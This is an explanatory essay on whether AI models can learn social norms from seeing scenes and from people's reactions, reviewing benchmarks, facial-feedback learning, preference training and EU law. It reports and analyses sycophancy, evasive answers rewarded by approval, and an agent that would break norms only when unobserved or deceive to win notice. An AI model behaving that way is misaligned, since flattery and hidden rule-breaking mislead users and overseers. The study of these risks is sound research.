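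The paper's own examples look more like errors of perception than ignorance of norms. Besides the imaginary railing, one model misidentified an exercise as a leg press, and another interpreted people who needed help with furniture as playing. The paper also attributes low scores on politeness and communication partly to the difficulty of perceiving facial expressions and body language.

Zamani and Ziaeetabar's survey finds that models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions and intentions. A model can list two women, a sofa and a doorway without recognising that the women are stuck. An annotator who counts identifying the objects as correct perception will then mistake the failure to see that the women need help for bad normative reasoning.

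Another experiment gives better evidence that a lack of knowledge about norms was part of the problem. The researchers stored the correct actions for half of the questions. For each remaining question, they found the five stored scenes with the most similar descriptions and added the correct actions from those scenes to GPT-4o's prompt. Its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Actions from randomly chosen scenes raised it only to 41.3%, so the similarity of the scenes mattered.

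GPT-4o had the same frames throughout, and the improvement came from a few lines of text. That gain of about nine points is half as large as the 19-point difference between giving it frames and giving it descriptions. Some of it may be illusory, though. The clips have 1.7 questions each on average, and the researchers describe splitting the data by question and activity, not by clip. If two questions about one clip fell on opposite sides of the split, the "similar case" could have been the same scene. (They also tried the method on footage from robots, but with only 11 questions.)

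### Newer models, and the pull of what others are doing

*Act2See* (2026) reports scores on a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions on which five annotators agreed. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 45.5% of these right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 48.9%, higher than GPT-4o.

The study then trained this small model to retrieve particular frames from the video as it reasoned, or to use an image generator to depict hypothetical scenes. Its score rose to 51.3%, a gain of about five questions out of 200, which could easily be chance.

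*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 543 of the original questions, all from scenes in which someone other than the wearer was doing something. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action 66.9% of the time and GPT-4o 56.7%. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, because the researchers selected the questions and didn't require a justification. Neither study gives results on this test for the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better.

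Jung and colleagues then replaced the last option, "none of the above", with something another person in the scene was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 32.4%, and it chose the other person's action more than half the time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 42.4%. When the new option was an action from an unrelated video, accuracy hardly changed for GPT-4o and fell by only four points for Gemini. So the larger drops came mainly from the new option matching what someone in the scene was doing.

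This isn't always a mistake. If another person is lifting one end of a sofa, it may be right to lift the other. To rule out such cases, the researchers built a separate test of 1,000 questions about photographs, using actions that only one person in the scene can perform. In one photograph, taken from behind home plate at a baseball game, the right choice is to act as the umpire. Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat, although the picture already shows a batter. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, while a person who tried 200 of them got 94.5% right.

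Copying other people is usually a good way to follow a descriptive norm, but many norms depend on a person's role. For example, serving the soup is usually the host's job, so a guest shouldn't copy it. A model that sees the scene has more behaviour to copy, so it also needs to keep track of which behaviour is appropriate for which role.

### When a picture makes the judgement worse

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, found that models could decide the same moral dilemma differently when it was presented as a picture. They tested six models under three conditions. In the text condition, the model was given a short statement of the dilemma. In the image condition, it was given a video-game-style scene with the dilemma written on it. In the caption condition, it first described the picture and copied out the writing,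 then decided from that text alone.

One experiment varied how many people the model would save and how many it would sacrifice by acting. With text, Llama 3.2-90B acted about 10% of the time when acting would sacrifice ten people for every one it saved, and about 60% of the time when the numbers were reversed. With images, it acted between 30% and 35% of the time whatever the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model, almost never acted with text and almost always acted with images, even when that meant sacrificing ten people to save one. The larger of two Qwen models was more consistent, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

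In this experiment, captions gave much the same results as text. The same models had written the captions from the same pictures, so the information had reached the models, and they used the numbers after putting them into words.

Yang and colleagues explain this by analogy with people. They suggest that pictures trigger fast, intuitive processing that overrides the more careful reasoning models do with text. The results don't require this explanation. The models could copy out the writing almost perfectly when asked, but they weren't asked to in the image condition and may have made little use of it. If so, having the model describe the scene before judging it would be a simpler remedy than retraining.

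That wouldn't always work. In another experiment, the dilemmas set moral values against each other, such as fairness against loyalty. Most models shifted towards care and loyalty whether they were given captions or images, so the extra detail itself seems to have changed the judgement here.

Some of the changes may also not have been for the worse. The researchers count it as a failure that models given images treated people from different demographic groups as equivalent. Most people might defend some of the distinctions that disappeared, but treating people alike regardless of race is hardly a moral defect. The insensitivity to numbers is clearer evidence of a problem, at least for LLaVA. Someone might refuse on principle to sacrifice anyone, but no familiar principle requires sacrificing ten people to save one.

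Everyday norms may work differently, since these dilemmas are about life and death and a cartoon with writing on it is an odd substitute for seeing a scene. Still, extra visual input has also worsened performance on tasks closer to everyday life. InternVL 2.5 did worse on the first-person videos than on descriptions of them, and it judged social behaviour in mime less accurately with the video than without it.

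### Learning from pictures beforehand

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of training on images. GPT-4o had been trained on images whether or not it was given the clip. The models that predicted Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour had also been trained on images.

DeepSeek R1, which takes only text, scored 36.5% when given descriptions of the first-person videos, compared with 21.0% for GPT-4o and 30.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This suggests that a model can do comparatively well at this kind of judgement without visual training if it is given a description of the scene. But DeepSeek R1 also reasons at length, as o3-mini does, and that could hide a benefit the other two models got from pictures.

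Developers could make a fair comparison by training two copies of one language model for the same number of steps, one on pictures with captions and the other on the captions alone. They would then give both copies the same typed questions about social behaviour. If the copy trained on pictures did better, it must have learned something from the pictures that it hadn't learned from the captions.

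Jung and colleagues made a broadly similar before-and-after comparison, but tested the models with pictures rather than typed questions. They trained five open models further on first-person images and videos. The models' average score for understanding first-person scenes barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.603 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the test of choosing an action, all five got worse, and their average fell from 29.9% to 18.2%.

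The researchers suggest that first-person footage usually shows the wearer's hands, so a model can learn to answer from what the hands are doing. That doesn't help with photographs that show no hands. When the researchers trained the models on examples of the distinction they were testing, all five improved, and Qwen3.5 went from 29.0% to 75.2%. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the question format. Even so, the two results suggest that what a model is trained to learn from pictures matters more than how many pictures it sees.

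If this also applies to norms, training a model on thousands of hours of video of dinner parties may achieve little unless the training rewards the model for connecting the host's glance with the guest's phone.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether text gives a model enough information, researchers would have to give one model the same scenes in several forms. They should also test norms that nobody has written down, because a model that has already read about a norm may not need the scene.

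Small communities have many implicit norms. Members of a choir, a restaurant kitchen or a climbing club share a sense of how long to wait before answering, how close to stand and how long to look at someone who has made a mistake. Researchers could check that a norm is implicit by showing members some clips and then asking them to state the rule. The norm counts as implicit if members agree on which clips show a breach but word the rule differently. The model should also do no better than chance before it has seen any examples.

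Suppose 40 such groups agree to be filmed. For each group, the model gets ten example scenes that include people's reactions. It then judges ten new scenes with the reactions cut out. The researchers run the whole test separately with each of these versions:

- a verbatim transcript
- a description by an outsider who doesn't know the norm
- a description by a member of the group, who may include any detail but may not say whether anyone broke a rule
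- the sound
- the silent video
- the sound and video together.

The test uses two descriptions so that it doesn't rely on one small model's account. The outsider's description shows what an ordinary written record would preserve, while the member's comes closer to the most that words can convey. Human newcomers should also take all six versions of the test, since people too do worse with a transcript than with a recording.

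| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sound and video beat both descriptions | Even careful writing leaves out something the model can use |
| Sound and video beat the outsider's description but not the member's | Words can convey the norm, but an ordinary observer doesn't know what to write down |
| The member's description beats sound and video | The model can use the cue but can't find it in the recording |
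| Every version leaves the model at chance, but newcomers learn | The model can't learn such norms from a few scenes |

With 400 new scenes in total, the test could detect a fairly large difference. If two versions lead to different results on 30% of the scenes (that is, the model is right with one and wrong with the other), the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

√(0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.027,

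or 2.7 percentage points. A difference of eight points would stand out, but one of three points would not. The real uncertainty would be larger, because scenes from the same group resemble each other. Adding more groups would therefore help more than filming the same ones for longer.

The test also needs a control to check that the model is learning from the reactions. The researchers would swap the reactions between example scenes, so that the frown follows the wrong act. If the model does just as well, it has learned the norm from what most people in the group do, or from something else in the recording.

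Another check could borrow the labelling used in *MM-SCALE* (2026), a collection of images paired with written scenarios. People rated how morally acceptable each scenario was, and labels record whether they relied on the text, the image or both. If group members labelled the new scenes similarly, adding video should help the model mostly on scenes where people needed to see what happened. An equally large gain on scenes where people relied only on the words would suggest that something else about the video version had helped.

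The same material could measure the effect of visual training. The two copies described earlier, one trained on pictures and one on captions, would both read the member's descriptions. Writing A for accuracy, the two effects are

effect of seeing = A(trained on pictures, video) − A(trained on pictures, description)

effect of visual training = A(trained on pictures, description) − A(trained on captions, description).

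Seeing the scene and visual training could both have large effects, or either could have none. GPT-4o's scores on the first-person videos allow a rough estimate only of the effect of seeing. That estimate is 39.8 − 21.0 = 18.8 points, which is probably too high because the descriptions were poor.

Filming 40 groups would be expensive. A much cheaper step would be to have people watch the clips behind the 200 questions in the smaller version of the first-person test and describe each scene without seeing the question. At ten minutes a clip, this would take about 33 hours and cost roughly $630 at the original annotators' hourly rate. It would cover only ordinary norms, and there would still be no sound. But if GPT-4o did as well with these descriptions as with the frames, the limitation attributed to language would be a limitation of Gemini 1.5 Flash instead.

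## Using people's reactions to train models

A model that recognises the host's frown can apologise on the spot. Developers now mostly use clicks as feedback for training, and they would have to turn the frown into a training signal too for the model to behave better at the next dinner.

In ordinary preference training, the reward model that learns from raters' clicks gives each reply a score *r*. For a choice between replies A and B, it usually assumes that

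P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, raters should pick it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95%.

Only the difference between the two replies' scores matters, so taking five points off both changes nothing. The clicks therefore can't show whether the raters liked both replies or found both insulting. A wince at each reply would tell these cases apart. A wince also comes at a particular moment, perhaps during the third sentence, while a click covers the whole reply. A long pause before the click might mean that the rater was torn or just that she reads slowly.

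### One frown, three possible causes

Researchers were training software on live human approval long before today's assistants existed. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, trains an agent (a program that acts in a game or controls a robot) while a person watches. In a situation *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the person may press one key to approve (+1) or another to disapprove (−1). TAMER learns to predict this feedback, H(*s*, *a*), and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

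*a* = argmax Ĥ(*s*, *a*).

In its simplest form, the agent considers only the next reaction, not what its action may lead to later.

People take time to react, so a key press may refer to something the agent did a second or two earlier. TAMER shares the feedback among recent actions according to how long reactions usually take. If *f* is the distribution of delays, an action that took place between *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds before the reaction gets the share

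∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *t*₁ to *t*₂.

The same rule could apply to a frown. Suppose a robot waiter clears a guest's plate, speaks over the host and refills a glass, taking one second for each, and the host then frowns. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that frowns most often began about a second and a half after a bad event. So suppose, using invented percentages, that 20% of frowns come less than one second after their cause, 60% come one to two seconds after it, and 20% come two to three seconds after it. The frown counts as −1, all estimates start at zero, and each moves halfway towards its new value.

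| Action | Seconds before the frown | Share of the frown | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the plate | 3 to 2 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Speaks over the host | 2 to 1 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| Refills the glass | 1 to 0 | 0.2 | −0.10 |

The robot now slightly avoids two harmless actions. If it interrupts the host again the next evening, this time between two other actions, and gets another frown with the same timing, its estimate for interrupting falls to −0.45. Its estimates for clearing plates and refilling glasses stay at −0.10.

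They may stay there for a long time because, in the version of TAMER described below, learning stops when the person gives no feedback, so calm faces don't clear an innocent action. The visitor at the lunch abroad, by contrast, treated a neutral face as evidence that there was no rule. TAMER also divides feedback among actions by timing alone. A guest who saw the host look at the robot's mouth as she frowned would not need a second evening to work out which action had bothered her.

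### Predicting key presses from faces

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trainers' facial expressions could replace key presses as feedback, because people soon tire of pressing keys. In the study, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained agents to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. Trainers gave plenty of feedback early on and far less later, as in previous TAMER studies.

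The researchers told some trainers that their facial expressions would also teach the agent, although only the key presses did. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of the relatives or friends they had come with. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether the trainer had pressed the positive or negative key, and tested it on people whose faces were not in its training data.

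| Group | Key presses predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 66% |
| Told that faces count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The differences between groups suggest that the network relied partly on exaggerated expressions. People who believed their faces counted moved their mouths more, and those competing moved almost the whole face more. Someone reading an assistant's reply alone at a desk is probably closest to the first group, and perhaps even less expressive.

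During the sessions, the agents learned from key presses, not faces. Li and colleagues later simulated learning from faces by replaying the recorded training with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. In three of the four groups, the agents did only a little better than agents that received random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, agents scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents given perfect predictions of which key the trainer had pressed. Finishing one level of the game is worth 100 points.

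The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because the network received only moments when someone had pressed a key. It never had to distinguish reactions to the agent from unrelated expressions, such as a trainer's smile at another person.

### Reactions that people did not mean as feedback

EMPATHIC removed the key presses. Cui and colleagues first learned a mapping from people's reactions to a "task statistic", a measure of how well the task is going, such as the reward for the latest event. They then used this mapping to infer the rewards when the agent wasn't given them.

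To make people care about the agent's success, the researchers paid them according to its earnings. Seventeen observers, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi that gained $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told the observers only that they were recording reactions for research. Because the researchers knew the reward for each event, they could train a network to predict the reward from the observer's facial movements and head position.

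Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the observers' faces alongside a disguised version of the game and ranking its three kinds of object from best to worst. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so clearly. The trained network also ranked the objects better than chance, using new recordings of the same observers.

In a live test, ten new people watched the taxi while it used their facial expressions to update its beliefs about the rewards. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi with nine of them, and with seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving. If two of the six possible rankings of the three objects lead to the best driving, namely those that put passengers first, guessing would succeed about a third of the time, so seven out of ten is encouraging but far from conclusive.

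The mapping also transferred to a different task, in which a robot arm sorted cans for recycling. The researchers averaged the reactions of up to 14 people to each of eight recordings and ranked the recordings by how positive the reactions were. This ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Averaging across people may make weak signals like these useful, and a popular assistant would have far more observers than this robot.

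The patterns of facial reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked very similar, so it was hard to tell from people's faces how bad an event was. Smiles were among the most common reactions but were not clearly linked to either good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval, which could lead a robot to take an embarrassed smile at its rudeness as encouragement.

In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques and colleagues used viewers' faces to improve a model that draws sketches. They recorded a small group's expressions as they looked at the model's drawings, then steered the model towards drawings predicted to get more positive expressions. Other viewers rated the new sketches more highly and responded with more positive expressions. Using finished drawings largely avoids the problem of delay, since viewers have only one thing to react to. But a smile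 could mean either that the viewer finds a drawn cat charming or that they are amused by a mistake, such as a fifth leg.

These systems are now outdated. Their agents chose between a few moves or adjusted a drawing, while a language model may write 500 words before anyone reacts.

### Mouse movements as preferences

Language models have mostly learned from signals that are easier to collect than faces. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, but nearly everyone on a computer moves a mouse.

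The researchers had 59 online workers question language models about topics of their choice. In 695 comparisons, the workers read two replies side by side and said which they preferred. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The researchers then used software to try to predict the preferences from these records and simple measures such as reply length.

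The researchers trained eight small models on the predicted preferences, using a version of direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Preferences predicted correctly | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the replies | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
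| Workers' own ratings | not applicable | 0.11 |

On these figures, mouse movements were about three times as useful as the workers' explicit ratings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the preferences predicted from mouse movements came with confidence levels, and the training gave more weight to the confident ones. The explicit ratings had no confidence levels, so the researchers used a different training objective for them. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the predictions from text and from gaze also had confidence levels and produced about the same gain as the ratings.

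The predictions may be less accurate than they look. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61% instead of 64%. Some measurements also covered the time when workers were entering their ratings, so the mouse data may partly reflect the act of rating, which ordinary users wouldn't do.

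It is also odd that adding gaze made the predictions slightly better but nearly halved the gain from training. The researchers suspect that the software learned from noise in the webcam data. (The mouse was most useful for long replies, perhaps because people have to scroll through them.)

These records mostly measure reading. People tended to read more of the reply they preferred. That is useful to know, but it is a less direct sign of someone's reaction than a wince, and someone may read every word of a reply because it is appalling.

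### Learning from the next message

A user's next message is often a reaction to the model's last reply. If someone asks for a condolence note and gets one with a cheerful emoji, they may write back, "She's just lost her husband, please take the emoji out." *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on such messages without ratings or a reward model.

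The method relies on the model's ability to understand a complaint once it has read it. It compares the probability of each token in the original reply under two conditions: with the conversation *x* alone, and with the user's later message *o* added as a hint. The training signal for token *y*_i is

A_i = log [ p(*y*_i | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / p(*y*_i | *x*, earlier tokens) ].

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model first gave the emoji a probability of 0.20 but gives it 0.01 with the complaint as a hint. The signal is log(0.01/0.20) ≈ −3.0, so training makes the emoji much less likely. If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its signal is about +0.4. A word whose probability doesn't change gets a signal of zero. The method can therefore pick out the part of the reply that caused the trouble, which the click can't do.

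Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this to about 14,000 real conversations with older ChatGPT models. They chose the collection because many of its conversations contained complaints or corrections. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved on every main test. Its success rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general test of helpfulness, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on helpfulness (37.9% to 46.1%) but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on mathematics and coding. Qwen3-8B gained less when the conversations were chosen at random. None of these tests measures social norms, and the main results don't include a comparison with explicit ratings.

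The method also adapted a model to one person's taste. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model's replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. Another language model simulated the user and judged the replies, but real people are less consistent about what they want.

People sometimes disapprove without saying so. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the collection ended after a single reply, so the method could learn nothing from them. Some of those users had what they needed, and others may have left in disgust. Changing the subject can also be a polite way to disapprove, but in the examples the researchers examined with an unrelated next message, the signal was close to zero and occasionally slightly positive.

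Nobody seems to have published a large language model trained on users' facial or vocal reactions to its own replies. Kimi-Audio learned to suit its answers to a speaker's tone, but its rewards came from an automatic judge rather than people's reactions. A company could have trained a model on such reactions privately, but the published evidence comes from small agents, a sketching model and substitutes for facial and vocal reactions, such as mouse input.

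### When an honest answer gets a bad reaction

People can react to the news in a reply rather than to the quality of the reply. Suppose people ask an assistant whether their novels are ready to send to publishers, and the novels aren't ready. Seven in ten look displeased when told "no", but only two in ten do when told "it has real promise", and everyone else looks pleased. If a displeased face counts as −1 and a pleased one as +1, the honest answer averages −0.4 and the evasive one +0.6, so training on these scores would favour the evasive answer.

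These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above tested whether facial feedback makes a model less honest. But EMPATHIC's mapping would not prevent this, because it takes in only the observer's reaction, not what the agent did or what alternatives it had. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly warn that users' messages may reward evasive or misleading answers.

An outside rater has an advantage here because she didn't write the novel. Developers could also check the answers for accuracy first, then use reactions only to choose between accurate ones. If people's reactions average −0.6 for a curt "no" and −0.2 for a kind, specific one, training will favour the second even though both disappoint people. The model would learn how to break bad news without learning to hide it.

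### What training on approval already does

Even ordinary ratings may have made assistants sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-5, for a broad form of sycophancy. They define it as protecting the user's "face", or desired self-image, more than is warranted.

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models did the following more often than people:

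| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The gap was about as large on 2,000 Reddit posts where the site's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. People may be blunter with strangers online than in person, so part of the gap may reflect their lack of tact. A friend speaking face to face would probably validate more than 22% of the time.

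Another test avoids this problem. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for a small Llama model. Some rewrites may have made the wrongdoer more sympathetic, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

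Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in the kind of data that developers use for preference training. Among replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred replies also avoided direct guidance slightly more often (58% versus 54%).

A five-point difference looks too small to matter, but training can magnify it. If the replies in each pair are otherwise independent, these figures imply that when only one reply validated the user, raters chose it about 55% of the time. In the formula for clicks, that corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.22. Preference training limits how far the model may move from its starting point with a setting called β, often 0.1. If training fully optimises the scores under that limit,

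new odds of validating = old odds × e^(0.22/β).

With β at 0.1, the odds rise about ninefold, so a model that validated users 35% of the time would end up doing so about 83% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and validation competes with everything else raters like. Still, the calculation shows how raters who slightly prefer reassurance could produce a model that reassures most users.

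Facial reactions could well strengthen this effect, because the person whose self-image is at stake would also be doing the rating. (Whether a model should aim for approval at all is a separate question.)

The same training method can also reduce sycophancy if the preferences are different. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer validation only where people had given it. Before training, the model validated users on advice questions 59 percentage points more often than people did. Afterward, it did so 12 points less often than people. Similar training did little to stop the model accepting users' framing, perhaps because a false assumption is harder to notice than a soothing phrase.

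### Whose frowns count

Because display rules differ between cultures, training on facial expressions would make some people's disapproval count for more than others'. Suppose two groups of equal size use an assistant, and half of the displeased people in the first group frown, but only a tenth in the second. One greeting offends everyone in the first group, and another offends everyone in the second. If each frown counts as −1 and anything else as zero, the first greeting averages −0.25 across all users and the second −0.05. A model trained on these scores would learn to use the second greeting, although both offend the same number of people.

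The example is hypothetical, but the differences it relies on are plausible. In the tea ceremony experiment, viewers in four countries saw different amounts of anger in the same faces. The people who supplied EMPATHIC's training data were mostly students in one university department, with an average age of 20. Cui and colleagues warn that their mapping may work badly for people unlike those in its training data, and suggest training it for particular users. This could correct for a user who rarely frowns, if the system had another way to detect when that person was displeased.

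People may also change their expressions once they know that a machine is learning from them, as the museum visitors did when the researchers told them that their faces would count. Cui and colleagues point out that someone could fake reactions to manipulate an agent that other people also depend on, such as a hospital robot. Keeping the system secret would avoid this, but then people couldn't consent to it. Researchers could also use the same technique to infer what someone believes from their reactions to political messages.

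### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition, which it defines as using biometric data to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions. Its explanatory text lists disgust, contempt and satisfaction as examples of emotions, so a system that treats frowns as disapproval would probably count as emotion recognition even if, like EMPATHIC, it never labels an emotion.

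Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. So an employer couldn't let an AI office assistant learn from its staff's frowns. Li and colleagues describe an earlier robot tutor that analysed the faces of 34 preschool children over two months and used the results as a reward for its learning. A company that sold such a robot to schools in the EU today would probably break the law.

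Outside work and education, the Act doesn't generally ban emotion recognition, but organisations that use it must tell the people exposed to it. Under the Act, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The duty doesn't bind private individuals who use a system at home, so a dinner guest's position is less clear than a restaurant customer's.

Training on what users type falls outside these rules because the words of a message aren't biometric data, though data protection law still applies. Mouse movements are less clear-cut because the Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. But using them to predict which of two replies someone prefers may not count as inferring an emotion.

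A restaurant with a robot waiter that learned from frowns would have to tell its customers. It would also have to keep the robot from reading its human waiters' faces, because the restaurant is their workplace.

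## Whether a model must care about disapproval

A robot waiter that has learned from thousands of frowns might predict accurately what will annoy the guests. It could then avoid doing those things, as a considerate human waiter would, or do them only when the guests aren't looking, as a dishonest one would.

Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes people's capacity for norms as a package of three abilities: learning the local rules, following them, and sanctioning people who don't. Someone can have the first ability without the second. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a condolence letter should mention the sender's holiday, and it correctly says no. The user then asks for the letter in a chatty style, and the assistant includes a line about the beach. When the user complains, it apologises and explains why the line was tactless.

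That example is invented, but Browning and LeCun describe a similar weakness in early chatbots in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*. A chatbot would apologise for a mistake, but it might also apologise for a correct answer if the user said it was wrong. So an apology was poor evidence that the chatbot had understood its mistake.

A simple formula separates predicting disapproval from giving it weight:

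score of an action = benefit − λ × P(disapproval).

Suppose the robot waiter drops a bread roll. Serving it anyway would save a trip to the kitchen, worth 3 points, but 90% of guests would disapprove. If λ, the weight given to disapproval, is zero, the robot serves the roll however well it predicts their reaction. If λ is 5, serving the roll scores 3 − (5 × 0.9) = −1.5, so the robot fetches a fresh one. Better perception makes the predicted probability of disapproval more accurate but doesn't change λ.

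### What holds people to a norm

Browning and LeCun wrote their essay when Microsoft and Google were adding chatbots to their search engines. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Norms differ from mere conventions because people punish those who break them, if only by avoiding them.
2. Punishment works because people have something to lose. They feel shame, and a single lie can make others doubt their whole character.
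3. A chatbot produces words that are statistically likely or that human raters have approved of. It has no reputation to defend and wants nothing from the conversation.
4. Offensive words can be statistically likely too, because trolls and conspiracy theorists wrote some of the training text.

They conclude that chatbots loosely conform to norms but aren't bound by them. A slightly different prompt can therefore turn a polite chatbot into a racist one, and programmers who fix failures one at a time will never fix them all.

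The argument supports its claim about what chatbots lack better than its claim about how they must behave. Developers can change both the training text and the training method, so the fourth premise describes a problem they can reduce. Browning and LeCun also say that we trust people with a history of being reliable and respectful, without examining their brains. By that standard, a chatbot with a long enough record of good behaviour could earn trust without feeling anything. They could reply that this record covers only the situations people have tried, while a person takes their sense of shame into new ones. That is a prediction about how often models will fail in unfamiliar situations, and researchers can test it.

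In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) tries to explain why people care about disapproval. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system with a built-in reward function, in which pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. One part of this function, which he calls Approval Reward, makes us feel good when people we like or admire seem pleased with us, and bad when they seem displeased. Imagining their reaction has the same effect, but weaker. Byrnes suspects that people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that the resulting feeling is sometimes what we call pride. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans can enjoy wearing them even when alone, and can enjoy mocking a stranger's skinny jeans.

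A reader objected that Approval Reward might keep people punishing norm violations but couldn't have started the practice, because punishing a liar wins approval only if others already understand the punishment as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that anger can begin with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister argues for sushi, the sister is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice gets angry. Once people learn that anger at an act shows dislike of it, they can use anger to show which norms they support. The reader found this plausible, though Byrnes hadn't worked out every step.

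The biology is speculative, since Byrnes attributes these effects to small groups of neurons that, as far as he knows, scientists have yet to identify. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the prevailing theory that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for norms, and proposes a cultural explanation. Her objection doesn't apply directly to Approval Reward, because that is a general drive that also produces status-seeking and blame-avoidance. But if people learn much of their motivation to follow norms from their culture, a machine might be able to learn it too.

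### Building in a substitute

One proposal in machine ethics is to socialise AI by making it sensitive to approval and disapproval. Its supporters argue that a complete list of human values is hard to write down, partly because people can't articulate many of them. Children acquire values anyway, because they respond to approval long before they can reason about right and wrong. Supporters conclude that people's reactions carry much of the information such a list would miss. A machine could learn from those reactions if it could read them and if its goals gave them weight. In the formula, developers would set that weight, λ, above zero and let the machine learn the rest from experience.

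Supporters of this approach agree with Browning and LeCun that predicting reactions isn't enough. They warn that a machine that understood people's feelings but gave them no weight could use that understanding to exploit people, as a psychopath might. But they don't think the machine needs to feel shame, as long as disapproval changes what it does.

A machine that tries to minimise the disapproval it detects could avoid people, fish for praise or discourage complaints. Supporters reply that such tactics should themselves count as violations, because they go against expectations the machine has internalised. This assumes the machine has already internalised the right expectations. If it has learned only to prevent frowns, it has no basis for counting a tactic that prevents them as a violation.

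Byrnes has a similar worry about ordinary rewards. He argues elsewhere that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following them rather than to take pride in following them, and it would deceive people when that worked better. Human Approval Reward is different because it also responds to private thoughts, such as imagining what a friend would say if they knew.

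He says nobody yet knows how to program this into an AI, and he strongly doubts it would work in a highly capable one, though he has no proof that it can't. Today's language models already behave in some ways as if they had Approval Reward, which he attributes to their imitation of people. He takes no position on whether that behaviour would last as they became more capable, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

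Even in people, the desire for approval has bad effects. Byrnes lists feigned ignorance, lying, sugar-coating and sycophancy among them. Training on ordinary ratings may already have made AI assistants sycophantic.

### Following norms without a reward for approval

Leibo and colleagues argue that even people don't need a built-in reward for approval to follow norms. In their theory, people act as if they were answering three questions: "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" People answer these by completing patterns learned from their culture.

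Remembering a rule or a sanction can change what a person does. In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. If she also remembers that eating apples is banned, she will probably eat the banana. The theory has no λ because it doesn't need a number for how much she fears disapproval.

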